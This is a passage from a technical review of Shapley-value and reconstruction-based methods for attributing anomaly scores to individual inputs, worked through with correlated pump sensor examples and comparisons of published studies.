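For a Gaussian model, the density of each subset is easy to compute because its mean and covariances can be read from the matching rows and columns of the full model. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, point out that subset densities also have simple formulas for mixtures of Gaussians, but that other models may need approximate methods such as random sampling.

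Computing Shapley values is much harder when no joint model can supply the subset densities and each subset needs its own model. To simulate a human analyst who sees only some of the inputs, Siddiqui and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subset, which worked for datasets with up to 11 inputs. A network-intrusion dataset with 41 inputs has 2.2 trillion subsets, so they trained classifiers only for the roughly 7,500 subsets that their experiment used. Separate models can also be slightly inconsistent with each other. The difference between their scores is then no longer a conditional term, and some of the inconsistency ends up in an input's share.

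Sampling is the usual way to reduce the computation. A program can draw random orders of the inputs and average each input's chain-rule terms over them. Each share is then an estimate, but the shares still add up to the whole score because the terms within every order do. Takeishi and Kawahara instead sample subsets and find the shares by a weighted least-squares fit. They use 2,048 samples plus two for each input, which would be 2,130 for the intrusion data.

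In some special cases, exact Shapley values don't require a sum over subsets. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a formula for D², but their value function fills in the missing inputs. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) derives equations for quadratic scores in linear causal models. The equations require a known causal order, which few detectors have.

### Does the average find the faulty input?

An input's first-place term, its score alone, is much cheaper than the full average. The average is worth computing only if it does better.

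Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two ends of the range that the Shapley value averages over. One method ranks inputs by their own densities, lowest first. The other ranks them by how much the density rises when an input is left out, which is roughly the Shapley term for adding that input last. They then counted how many inputs a simulated analyst had to see, in ranked order, to recognise an anomaly. Across more than 10,000 test sets built from seven public datasets, ranking by the inputs' own densities was significantly better on four of the datasets and never significantly worse. On the intrusion data, the analyst needed little more than one input on average.

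This favours the method that needs less computation, but for most of the seven datasets a perfect ranking also needed only about one input, so accounting for correlations could help little. When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the analyst's own probabilities, methods that accounted for the inputs already shown often beat those that scored each input alone.

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, examine the Shapley value's averaging over subsets by comparing two tests for a sensor whose reading an attacker may have altered. Only normal data are available for training. The value function v is the negative log-density of each subset of readings. One test flags a sensor when its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and the other flags it when v for that sensor alone exceeds a threshold. Each test uses the threshold that gives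 the fewest errors.

They prove that the two tests are identical when the sensors are independent. The density of any subset is then the product of its sensors' separate densities, so a sensor adds the same amount whichever sensors came before it, and its average over all orders is that same amount. In 20 million simulated cases with a standard deviation of 2 and a shift of 10, both tests were wrong 0.87% of the time.

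The same holds for any value function that adds up one term per input, as naive Bayes does. The naive Bayes Shapley values for "gift" and "card" are therefore still inflated, at 3.0 each.

The two tests give different results when the sensors are correlated. Blum and colleagues simulate two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attack only sensor 2, adding a constant to its reading. As the constant grows, the probability that the Shapley test wrongly flags sensor 1 approaches one. The test on sensor 1's own reading flags it at the same low rate however large the attack is.

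The formula for the Shapley value explains why. On the scale of D², with standardized readings, sensor 1 gets

φ₁ = ½ [x₁² + (x₁ − ρx₂)² / (1 − ρ²)]

The second term is sensor 1's surprise given sensor 2. If sensor 2 reads far too high, sensor 1's reading is far too low relative to it, even when sensor 1 is at its average. If the correlation is 0.8, sensor 1 is at 0 and sensor 2 is shifted by *a* standard deviations, then φ₁ is 0.89*a*². Although sensor 1 is healthy, its φ₁ is 8.0 for a shift of 3 and 22.2 for a shift of 5, compared with an average of 1 in normal operation.

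Suppose an engineer sets the limit for φ₁ at about 5.5, which only 1% of normal pairs exceed. A shift of 3 standard deviations in sensor 2 then pushes φ₁ over the limit about 80% of the time, and a shift of 5 does so more than 99.9% of the time. A large enough shift will defeat any fixed limit, because the score wrongly attributed to sensor 1 grows with the square of the shift.

The result matters less to an engineer who only wants to know which sensor to inspect first. In the same example, sensor 2 gets 1.89a², more than twice as much as sensor 1. The attacked sensor gets the larger share in about 94% of cases with a shift of 3, and in more than 99% with a shift of 5. Blum and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question about each sensor separately, and Shapley values are much worse at answering it than at ranking the two sensors. But the ranking depends only on the separate scores, as the difference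 x₁² − x₂² shows, so the engineer could get it without computing Shapley values.

The test on a single reading has the opposite weakness. It ignores the other sensors, so it never flags one sensor because of what another reads, but it also can't detect a broken correlation. It therefore flags neither sensor in Example A. A sensor stuck at its average is never flagged, because that reading has the lowest possible score on its own.

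### When the value function is a likelihood ratio

Fang and Blum repeat the comparison with a risk score, using the log-likelihood ratio of each subset as the value function. With independent sensors, the Shapley test and the single-reading test are again identical. They also prove that the two tests make different decisions when an attacker shifts the reading of one of two correlated Gaussian sensors by a constant or a random Gaussian amount, and when the shift is constant but the data have heavier tails. The tests differ because sensor 1's Shapley value depends on sensor 2's reading, while its single-reading score does not.

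In the pump example, this dependence gives the bearing a share of the score even when the only fault is a motor sensor that reads 2 units too high. In Example A, the log-likelihood ratio is 2 for the motor reading alone, 0 for the bearing reading alone, and 10.53 for the pair, so the motor's Shapley value is 6.26 and the bearing's is 4.26. Yet the bearing is healthy under both hypotheses, faulty motor sensor and no fault. The dummy axiom doesn't reduce its share to zero because adding the bearing reading to the motor reading gives strong evidence that the motor isn't really hot.

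In Example B, the shares are 1.74 for the motor and −4.26 for the bearing. A high motor reading alone suggests the fault, but a bearing at its expected temperature is strong evidence against it. For a risk score, a share measures how much evidence an input provides, and that evidence may be about a different input. The bearing's large negative share therefore doesn't mean that the bearing needs replacing.

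The sign of a strong correlation can't decide which test is better, although Fang and Blum claim that the Shapley test is better when the correlation is positive. Multiplying every reading of sensor 2 by −1 turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 but leaves every likelihood ratio unchanged, so the Shapley test makes the same number of errors. Their proof assumes that a coefficient is positive when it has the same sign as the correlation, and it drops a noise term that is not small. Their simulations are also unreliable here. For a correlation of 0.8, a standard deviation of 2 and a shift of 5, they report an error rate of 0.0009 for the Shapley test, but the best possible test has an error rate of about 0.019.

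The correct error rates for this case follow from the paper's formula for the Shapley value. The shift is 2.5 standard deviations, and half of the cases are attacked. The test on sensor 1's reading is wrong 10.6% of the time and the Shapley test 2.5% of the time, whether the correlation is 0.8 or −0.8. The best possible test compares sensor 1's reading with the value predicted from sensor 2 and is wrong 1.9% of the time. Normal readings vary around that prediction with a standard deviation 0.6 times the original, so the same shift is easier to detect. The Shapley test does nearly as well because half of the Shapley value comes from the likelihood ratio of the pair. The same calculation shows that the Shapley test has a lower error rate than the test on sensor 1's reading at every nonzero correlation.

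The 2025 result, in which the Shapley test flagged a healthy sensor almost every time, seems to contradict this because the two studies assume attacks on different sensors. In the 2026 study, only sensor 1 can be attacked, so any disagreement between the sensors is evidence against sensor 1, and a test that uses the disagreement must do better than one that ignores it. In the 2025 study, the attack is on sensor 2, and the test wrongly counts the same disagreement against sensor 1. Disagreement is evidence against one sensor only to the extent that there is reason to trust the other, and the density of normal readings is not such a reason.

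## Shapley values that fill in the missing inputs

Subset-density Shapley needs a density for every subset of the inputs, and most detectors don't provide these densities. Methods usually fill in the missing inputs with substitute values and score the completed case. The value function v(S) is then that score, or the average score if the program tries several sets of substitutes.

Suppose the motor reads 2 and the bearing reading is treated as missing. A mean fill sets the bearing to its average, 0. A marginal fill draws bearing readings at random from the normal data and ignores the motor. A conditional fill draws them from the normal cases in which the motor also reads 2, so the draws centre on 1.8. Takeishi and Kawahara instead search for a bearing reading that makes the anomaly score low and is not too far from the observed reading.

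The Shapley formula stays the same, so any difference between the results comes from how the missing inputs are filled in. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list 15 Shapley-based methods that use nine different ways of removing an input. They warn that methods satisfying the same axioms can still give contradictory results.

### The mean fill

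For the pump, the mean fill gives these values of D²:

| Known inputs | Example A (2, 0) | Example B (4, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Motor only | 21.05 | 84.21 |
| Bearing only | 0 | 68.21 |
| Both | 21.05 | 16 |

In Example A, the motor adds 21.05 in either order because the bearing is at its mean, so the shares are (21.05, 0). In Example B, the motor adds 84.21 if it comes first and −52.21 if it comes second, which averages 16. The bearing adds 68.21 if it comes first and −68.21 if it comes second, which averages 0, so the shares are (16, 0).

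Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that this average has a simple formula for any number of inputs. Write dⱼ for the deviation xⱼ − μⱼ. The share of input k is

φₖ = dₖ × Σⱼ ωₖⱼdⱼ

The formula multiplies the precision matrix by the list of deviations, takes entry k of the result, and multiplies it by the deviation of input k.

To prove this, note that a filled-in input has a deviation of 0. When only the inputs in S are known, D² is therefore the sum of dⱼdₗωⱼₗ over the pairs within S. Adding input k raises it by

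dₖ²ωₖₖ + 2dₖ Σ dⱼωⱼₖ, summed over the inputs j in S

The first term is the same for every S. The second term has a factor of 2, but each other input j comes before k in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders cancels it. This leaves dₖ²ωₖₖ plus the sum of dₖdⱼωⱼₖ over all the other inputs j, which is the formula. Adding up the shares of all the inputs gives the sum over pairs that defines D².

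The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Entry k of the precision matrix times the deviations equals the gap between input k and the value that all the other inputs predict for it, divided by the variance that remains around that prediction. So

φₖ = (deviation from the mean) × (deviation from the prediction) / (remaining variance)

An input gets a large share only if it is far from both its mean and its predicted value. The bearing's share is 0 in both examples because in Example A it is 1.8 below its predicted value but exactly at its mean, and in Example B it is far from its mean but exactly at its predicted value.

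The mean fill also gives the same result as integrated gradients, which moves the inputs together in a straight line from a reference case to the observed one and adds up each input's effect along the way. If the reference is the mean, the slope of D² for input k at a fraction t along the line is 2t × Σⱼ ωₖⱼdⱼ. Multiplying the slope by dₖ and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives φₖ, because the integral of 2t is 1. The two methods agree here because D² is quadratic, but they can differ for other anomaly scores.

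The formula removes the need to evaluate every subset of the inputs. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) applies it to records from Austria's highest weather station, with five measurements for each of twelve months. That makes 60 inputs per year, which have more than 10¹⁸ subsets. The analysis flags 23 of 127 years. For 2022, the largest shares go to a very sunny March and to low proportions of snow in May, June and August. If a program replaces a measurement's twelve monthly values together, as one input, that input's share is the sum of the twelve separate shares. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to curves recorded over time, so that each measurement gets a share for each time interval.

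The 2022 preprint by Mayrhofer and Filzmoser mistakenly equates the score of the mean-filled case with the squared Mahalanobis distance of the known inputs on their own. In Example A with only the motor known, the mean-filled score is 21.05 and the squared distance is 4. The two agree for all input values only when the known inputs are uncorrelated with the missing ones. Otherwise the mean-filled score is usually higher, because an average bearing reading beside a hot motor is itself an anomaly. The mistake doesn't affect the formula, since the proof uses the filled-in case throughout. Mayrhofer and colleagues and the 2024 weather paper review the definition and the formula without repeating the claim. But a reader who accepted it would think mean-fill and subset-density Shapley were the same method, when they divide the score of Example A as (21.05, 0) and (12.53, 8.53) respectively.

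### Where the mean fill goes wrong

When a single isolated fault hits a case that is otherwise exactly average, the mean fill gives the whole score to the faulty input. Two faults can break it. Suppose that the motor and the bearing are both at their average temperatures, but the motor sensor reads 3 too high and the bearing sensor reads 1 too high. The score is 24.2, and the shares are

- motor: 3 × (3 − 0.9) / 0.19 = 33.2
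- bearing: 1 × (1 − 2.7) / 0.19 = −8.9

The bearing sensor is faulty, but its share is negative. The arithmetic is right, because with the motor at 3, the bearing's false reading makes the pair look more normal. If the bearing sensor had worked properly and read 0, the score would have been 47.4. But a reviewer who assumes that a negative share means a sensor is working would miss the fault. For the same case, subset-density Shapley gives the motor 16.1 and the bearing 8.1.

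Mayrhofer and Filzmoser test how well the shares locate altered inputs. Their basic procedure repeatedly moves the inputs with the largest shares a step towards their means and recomputes the shares, until D² is below its 99% limit. It flags the inputs it moved as possibly altered. A second procedure replaces each input's mean with a reference value predicted from the inputs that are not flagged.

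The two procedures can give opposite results. In one example, five inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.9 have values of 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. D² is 44.9, far above the limit of 15.09, and the mean-fill shares are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84. The mean-based procedure attributes the anomaly to the last three inputs, and the prediction-based one attributes it to the first two. The researchers note that the example doesn't show which inputs are at fault, since the last three sensors may read too high or the first two may read too low.

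Their simulations do have known answers, because the researchers altered specific inputs. The simulations use 5 to 40 inputs and three patterns of correlation, and repeat each setting 50 times. The table gives average results for faults in which the combination of readings is strange but no single reading is very unusual. Precision is the proportion of flagged inputs that were altered, and recall is the proportion of altered inputs that the procedure flagged.

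| Correlations | Mean-based: precision | Mean-based: recall | Prediction-based: precision | Prediction-based: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| −0.9 between neighbours, fading with distance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

With low correlations, the mean-based procedure is a good choice because it misses fewer altered inputs, and it balances precision and recall slightly better than the prediction-based procedure and an established method that the researchers also tested. With strong correlations, about 45% of the inputs it flags were not altered, compared with 8% for the prediction-based procedure. When the researchers instead shifted a group of inputs in the same direction, the gap at strong correlations was smaller, with a precision of 0.69 for the mean-based procedure and 0.89 for the prediction-based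 one.

Some real errors are so large that the choice of method hardly matters. In a dataset of 245 cars from the BBC's *Top Gear* website, all three methods attributed the largest share of the Ssangyong Rodius's score to acceleration, which the dataset wrongly listed as 0.

Outside Gaussian models, the mean may not be a sensible value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the missing inputs are set to zero, a man's gender gets a share of 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Filling in the mean removes this dependence on the coding, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. Filling in a single value also gives no credit to any input that matches it, as the bearing does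 in Example A.

### Drawing the missing values from data

A program can avoid relying on one substitute by trying many and averaging the scores. For D², this changes surprisingly little.

With a marginal fill, v(S) is the mean-fill score plus an amount that depends on which inputs are missing but not on the readings. In the same average over orders, this amount contributes −1 to each input's share, so the marginal shares are the mean-fill shares minus 1. With a conditional fill of Gaussian data, v(S) is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the known inputs alone, plus 1 for each missing input, so the conditional shares are the subset-density shares minus 1.

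Subtracting 1 from each share makes sense because 1 is each input's average share in normal operation under both methods. When no inputs are known, filling them all in at random gives the average score of normal cases, which for D² is the number of inputs. The shares therefore add up to the score minus that average, which for Example A is 19.05 instead of 21.05.

For the pump, the fills give these results, with the motor's share first:

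| Fill | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (21.05, 0) | (16, 0) |
| Marginal | (20.05, −1) | (15, −1) |
| Conditional | (11.53, 7.53) | (8.52, 5.48) |
| Lowest possible score | (12.53, 8.53) | (9.52, 6.48) |

The last row uses the fill that Takeishi and Kawahara propose, but without its limit on distance from the observed case. Among pairs with a given motor reading, D² is lowest when the bearing has its predicted value, and that lowest score equals the score of the motor reading alone. Searching for the lowest score therefore gives the same shares as the subset density. So for Gaussian data the four fills give only two different divisions, apart from the constant 1, depending on whether the substitutes follow the correlation with the known inputs.

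Other anomaly scores need more work, such as the reconstruction error of principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only a few of a case's principal components. This error is a sum of one squared error per input, but those terms may be poor attributions. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, observes that a large error on one input may come from abnormal behaviour in another.

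In the pump example, if PCA keeps only one component, it reconstructs both temperatures as their average. Example A becomes (1, 1), and each input has a squared error of 1. Two standardized inputs always get equal errors this way, so you can't tell from the errors which sensor failed.

Takeishi fills in the missing inputs conditionally, defining v(S) as the expected reconstruction error of the whole case given the known inputs, divided by the number of inputs. Probabilistic PCA treats the data as Gaussian, so this expectation can be computed exactly, without random draws. The main alternative, training a separate PCA model on each subset of inputs, requires keeping a great many models and choosing the number of components for each.

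For Example A, this method gives the motor 0.96 and the bearing 0.94, before dividing by the number of inputs. This is hardly better than equal shares, because with only two inputs there is no third reading to help identify which one is abnormal.

Takeishi trained PCA with eight components on 300 vehicles described by 11 features, such as price, engine size and fuel efficiency. Each of the 957 trials then changed one feature of one of 87 other vehicles, replacing its value with the highest in the test set. In one trial, the altered feature was weight, but engine size had the largest reconstruction error. Over all the trials, the Shapley values ranked the altered feature near the top more often than the raw errors did. They also did so when the replacement was the lowest value. There is no shortcut for computing the sum over subsets here, so the program estimates it by sampling random orders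 of the features.

### Searching for a low score

Takeishi and Kawahara object to both ways of filling in missing inputs for explaining anomalies. A fixed reference such as the mean ignores the particular case and which inputs are missing. A conditional fill takes both into account, but it requires the distribution of the missing inputs given readings that may themselves be anomalous. The training data contain few or no such cases, so an estimate of that distribution would be unrealistic.

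The value function is the lowest anomaly score that can be reached near the observed case by changing the missing inputs while holding the known inputs at their observed values. If the score stays high even at the best values for the missing inputs, the known inputs must be responsible. The search works with any detector whose score has a computable gradient, including neural networks.

A penalty added to the score keeps the search near the observed case. It squares each missing input's change, measured as a fraction of the observed value, then averages these squares and multiplies by a small constant, usually 0.01. Results changed little when this constant was between 0.001 and 0.1.

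The paper's penalty measures a change as a fraction of the observed value, so any change from 0 is infinitely large and the search can't move an input that reads 0. This is a flaw because the paper's numerical data are standardized, which makes 0 an average reading. The bearing in Example A reads 0, so the penalty holds it there, and the shares become (21.05, 0), the same as with the mean fill. If the bearing had read 0.1, the search with the motor known would have moved it to 1.53, most of the way to its predicted value. A tiny difference in an ordinary reading can therefore switch the method from one way of dividing the score to the other.

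A separate search for every subset would take too long, so the method runs only one more search than there are inputs. One search leaves all the inputs free, and each of the others holds a single input at its observed value. To fill in the missing inputs for a larger subset, the method averages the result of the free search with the results of the searches for each input in the subset. This is reportedly fast enough for a few hundred inputs.

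The shortcut also changes the shares. Without the penalty, the free search for the pump ends at the mean, (0, 0), and the search that holds the motor at 2 ends at (2, 1.8). Averaging the two results sets the bearing to 0.9, halfway between the mean fill and the predicted value. The shares are then (14.66, 6.39) in Example A and (11.14, 4.86) in Example B. Both are a quarter of the way from the subset-density shares to the mean-fill shares.

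Takeishi and Kawahara compared this method with others on six datasets with 6 to 274 inputs and four detectors. The detectors were a mixture of Gaussians, two scores from a neural network that compresses its inputs, and DAGMM, which fits a density model to a neural network's compressed output and reconstruction errors. For each of the 24 pairs of dataset and detector, they took 100 normal test cases and added between 1 and 2 standard deviations of noise, up or down, to one randomly chosen input. In the one dataset with yes-or-no inputs, they flipped the input instead.

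They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 if it ranks the altered input first, ½ if it ranks it second, ⅓ if it ranks it third, and so on, averaged over the cases. Averaging their results over the pairings gives:

| Method | All 24 pairings | Without DAGMM |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a low score | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Fill from the 8 normal cases most like this one | 0.60 | 0.65 |
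| Integrated gradients from the mean | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fill from 8 cluster centres of the training data | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The search has the best average and beats integrated gradients in 16 pairings, ties in 5 and loses in 3. But much of its lead over integrated gradients comes from DAGMM, for which integrated gradients almost always ranked the altered input low. The cluster centres, a crude marginal fill, do worst.

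Scoring each input alone is possible for two of the detectors. Over those 12 pairings of detector and dataset, it averages 0.61 and the search about 0.75, but the results are uneven. With the Gaussian mixture, scoring inputs alone gets 0.87 on the network-intrusion data and the search gets 0.56. On a dataset with 166 inputs, scoring inputs alone gets 0.06 and the search gets 0.95.

These tests involve only isolated faults, but the experiments also covered real anomalies from four of the datasets. Nobody knew which inputs were at fault in those anomalies, so the correct answer was taken to be the input that differed most between the normal cases as a group and the anomalous cases as a group. Over the eight pairings where every method applies, scoring inputs alone averages 0.55, and both the search and integrated gradients average 0.56. One reason may be that this standard treats the same input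 as correct for every anomaly in a dataset, although individual anomalies can differ. The experiments therefore support using the search on isolated faults but give no reason to prefer it on real anomalies.

### The dispute over risk models

Most of the argument over marginal and conditional fills has taken place outside anomaly detection, in work on models that predict outcomes such as loan default or death. Chen and colleagues trace the split to the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, now the most popular Shapley method for explaining such models. In it, Lundberg and Lee defined the value function with a conditional fill but recommended a marginal fill in practice, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Many authors have since treated the two as rivals, often calling the marginal fill "interventional" and the conditional fill "observational".

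A linear model shows the difference. Let the risk score be

f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

where the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. With a marginal fill, the share of input 1 is β₁x₁. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the share with a conditional fill:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores input 1, β₁ is 0 and the marginal share is 0. The conditional share is ρβ₂x₁/2, which is nonzero unless ρ, β₂ or x₁ is 0.

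Suppose the pump's risk score is twice the motor reading and doesn't depend on the bearing. In Example B, the score is 8. The marginal shares are (8, 0), and the conditional shares are (4.76, 3.24). If the motor reads 0 and the bearing reads 2, the score is 0, which is average. The marginal shares are both 0, but the conditional shares are −1.8 for the motor and +1.8 for the bearing. The bearing's share is positive because its reading makes a hot motor more likely, and the motor's share is negative because its reading shows that the motor isn't hot.

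Rozenfeld lists Datta, Sen and Zick, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Janzing and colleagues among the defenders of marginal fills. Their basic argument is that an input the model never uses should get no credit. Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Someone debugging the model would waste time on an input it doesn't use.

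Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument for the marginal fill, based on their separation of the program from the world. Typing a new number into the motor field doesn't change the number in the bearing field, however closely the two temperatures are linked in the pump. To find the effect of the motor field alone, a program should therefore set it to the observed value and let the other fields vary as they normally do, which is what a marginal fill does. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the marginal value function is the expected output under do(X_S = x_S), where "do" means setting the inputs by intervention rather than observing them at those values.

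On the other side, Rozenfeld lists Aas, Jullum and Løland, and Frye and colleagues. They object mainly that marginal fills give the model cases that can't exist. If a person is known to be under 16 and the program draws the other inputs at random, some of the resulting people will hold driving licences. In Example B, when the motor is known to be at 4, about 99% of the bearing readings that a marginal fill draws lie more than three standard deviations from the value predicted from the motor.

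A model's output is largely arbitrary for cases unlike any in its training data. If the motor and bearing readings were always equal, a model that uses only the motor reading and one that uses only the bearing reading would make the same prediction for every real pump. Marginal fills would give all the credit to the motor in the first model and to the bearing in the second. Conditional fills would split the credit evenly in both, because they only produce cases on which the models agree.

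Spreading credit over correlated inputs can also be useful. A lender may leave a legally protected characteristic out of a model but include inputs that reveal it. Conditional shares can expose this by giving the omitted characteristic nonzero credit, while marginal shares give it zero.

The axioms can't settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues and Rozenfeld both point out that the dummy axiom concerns the value function, not the model. An input that changes the conditional expectation isn't a dummy, even if the model never uses it, so giving it credit doesn't violate the axiom, though opponents of conditional fills sometimes argue that it does.

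Rozenfeld instead argues against conditional fills on causal grounds. If the motor warms the bearing, the causal shares for the two inputs come from applying the chain rule with the motor first. If the bearing warms the motor, the bearing goes first. The conditional Shapley value averages the two results, which corresponds to each input causing the other. But when a hot pump room warms both parts, neither input causes the other. On this basis, Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed and considers the marginal approach's problems practical, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

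The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a reader interprets the shares as causal effects. A conditional expectation doesn't need a causal link in either direction. A bearing at 3.6 is evidence of a hot motor, whatever warmed them both, and a reviewer may want to know how much evidence each reading provides. As Chen and colleagues explain, the causal argument for marginal fills concerns interventions on the numbers going into the model, not on the things those numbers describe. It can therefore establish which field moved the score, but not which part of the pump to replace.

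Chen and colleagues recommend marginal fills for understanding how a model computes its output, and conditional fills for understanding what information it depends on. The earlier *True to the Model or True to the Data?* takes the same position. Others adjust the Shapley value using a causal graph, but Chen and colleagues consider this less practical because the graph is usually unknown.

Both sides argue mainly about models that predict outcomes, and the objection about impossible cases changes when the score is an anomaly score. A density model is meant to give unlikely combinations high scores, so it is reasonable to score an average bearing reading beside a hot motor, and the result is meaningful. But that result then becomes part of the attribution. In Example B, the marginal fill gives a value of 89.5 when only the motor is known, although the case's actual score is 16, and the negative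 terms for adding the bearing have to cancel the excess.

The same problem affects the log-likelihood ratio for a motor sensor that reads 2 units too high. For the pump, this risk score is

10.53x₁ − 9.47x₂ − 10.53

The model is linear, uses both inputs, and gives normal cases an average score of −10.53. Example B scores −2.53, so the shares have to add up to 8. The marginal shares are +42.1 for the motor and −34.1 for the bearing, while the conditional shares are +8 and 0. The marginal shares are huge and opposing because the fill pairs a very hot motor with an average bearing before the real bearing reading lowers the score. The conditional method gives the bearing nothing because its reading is exactly the value expected from the motor reading. This hides that the agreement between the two readings is the main evidence against a faulty motor sensor.

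## Asking what change would make the case normal

A repair replaces an input's reading to see whether the case then looks normal, whereas filling in a missing input helps to work out what the other inputs contribute. In the simplest version, a program sets one input to the value that the others predict, leaves the rest unchanged, and records how far the score falls.

### Repairing one input

Write dⱼ for the deviation of input j from its mean, and gₖ = Σⱼ ωₖⱼdⱼ for entry k of the precision matrix times the deviations. Lowering input k by an amount f changes the score to

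D²(f) = D² − 2fgₖ + f²ωₖₖ

This is a parabola in f, and its lowest point is at f = gₖ/ωₖₖ. In the mean-fill formula, gₖ was the gap between input k and its predicted value, divided by the variance that remains around the prediction. The diagonal entry ωₖₖ is 1 divided by that same variance. The best f is therefore the gap itself, so the best repair moves the input exactly to its predicted value. The score then falls by

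gₖ²/ωₖₖ = (deviation from the prediction)² / (remaining variance)

When an input is replaced by the value the others predict, the score falls by that input's chain-rule term when it comes last, which is also Hawkins's term for that input. In Example A the falls are 21.05 for the motor and 17.05 for the bearing, which add up to more than the score because either repair makes the other unnecessary. In Example B the falls are 3.04 and 0, so neither reading seems to matter, although the score of 16 is far above the limit. The two readings agree, so replacing either one with the value the other predicts changes the score little.

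With only two inputs, the fall for the motor equals D² minus the bearing's own score, and the fall for the bearing equals D² minus the motor's own score. The reading further from its mean therefore always has the larger fall, as with subset-density Shapley values.

A third reading can narrow the choice of repair. Suppose the pump also has an oil thermometer, every pair of temperatures has a correlation of 0.9, and the readings are 2 for the motor and 0 for the bearing and the oil. D² is 27.14, against a limit of 11.34 for three inputs. Repairing the motor reading reduces D² to 0. Repairing the bearing or oil reading reduces it only to 21.05, so only the motor repair brings D² under the limit.

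### Reconstruction-based contributions

Process engineers call this fall a reconstruction-based contribution. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, a 2008 conference paper by Alcala and Qin, defines it for any score of the form xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix of weights. The contribution of input k is the square of entry k of Mx, divided by the diagonal entry mₖₖ of M. D² has this form, with the precision matrix as M. So do the reconstruction error of PCA and a combined index, which is the sum of the reconstruction error and the squared Mahalanobis distance of the retained components, each divided by its alarm limit.

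Older contribution plots split the score into squares that add up to it. For the reconstruction error, these are the squared errors of the inputs. Alcala and Qin prove that the largest square can belong to a healthy input however large the fault is. When only one input is off its mean, their own method always gives that input at least as large a contribution as any healthy one. If input j is off by f, its contribution is mⱼⱼf², and that of a healthy input i is mᵢⱼ²f²/mᵢᵢ. The first is at least as large as the second because the score is never negative, which implies that mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ is at least mᵢⱼ².

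"At least as much" allows ties. If PCA keeps one component for the pump, the reconstruction error of Example A is 2, and repairing either reading removes all of it. D² separates the two sensors only narrowly, because when the motor sensor alone is off, the healthy bearing sensor still gets ρ², or 81%, of the motor's contribution.

Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six sensors driven by three hidden variables. The reconstruction error detected 78.4% of them. Of the detected faults, the faulty sensor had the largest contribution in 78.3% with the older method and 90.9% with reconstruction. Using contributions to the combined index for the same faults raised these rates to 95.3% and 97.9%, so the choice of index mattered more than the method.

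Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues report in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013) that the guarantee for one faulty sensor fails for two. They found that the older squares, reconstruction, and the product of each input's deviation with gₖ (for D², the mean-fill Shapley share) all suffer from "smearing", in which a fault raises the contributions of healthy inputs. Stronger correlation makes it worse. Reconstruction can't avoid smearing because it predicts a healthy input partly from the faulty one. Reconstruction-based contributions to the reconstruction error were best at locating small single faults, but came third of four methods when there were two simultaneous faults. Picking the sensors furthest from their means did best overall.

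Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore advise engineers to detect faults with a joint score but locate them from the separate readings, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning. Checking each reading separately suits faults that are large compared with ordinary variation, but it misses a sensor stuck at its average.

Engineers still use the method. *Root-KGD* (2024) combines it with a knowledge graph, which stores known relations between things, to look for the root causes of industrial faults. *ABIGX* (2023) argues that most extensions to nonlinear models treat the variables one at a time and so neglect how they interact.

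### Repairing several inputs

A program can also repair several inputs at once. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019) prove in *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* that when some of a case's Gaussian inputs are set to their expected values given the untouched ones, the remaining score is that of the untouched inputs alone. The search for a low score showed the same for one of the pump's readings. The natural choice is then the smallest set of repairs that brings the score under the limit.

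A program can look for this set by adding a fixed penalty for each repair to the remaining score and minimizing the total. The table uses a penalty of 6.63, the 99% limit for one input.

| Inputs repaired | Example A: score left | Example A: with price | Example B: score left | Example B: with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.05 | 21.05 | 16 | 16 |
| Motor | 0 | 6.6 | 12.96 | 19.6 |
| Bearing | 4 | 10.6 | 16 | 22.6 |
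| Both | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |

The smallest repair changes the motor in Example A and both inputs in Example B. Repairing inputs together therefore solves the problem in Example B, where neither input seemed to matter when repaired alone.

In Example A, repairing the bearing reading would also make the case normal, and the motor is chosen only because an average bearing reading is more common than a warm motor. That is weak evidence about which sensor failed. With a motor reading of 2 and a bearing reading of −2, there is not even this evidence. Either repair lowers the score from 80 to 4, so a program that reports only one of them is choosing arbitrarily.

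The smallest set of repairs can also be wrong. Suppose the motor, bearing and oil are all at their average temperatures, but a shared wiring fault makes the motor and bearing sensors read 2 too high. Repairing the oil reading, the only correct one, leaves a score of 4.21, while repairing either faulty reading alone leaves 21.05. Preferring few repairs amounts to a majority vote among correlated inputs, which works if faults are rare and occur independently.

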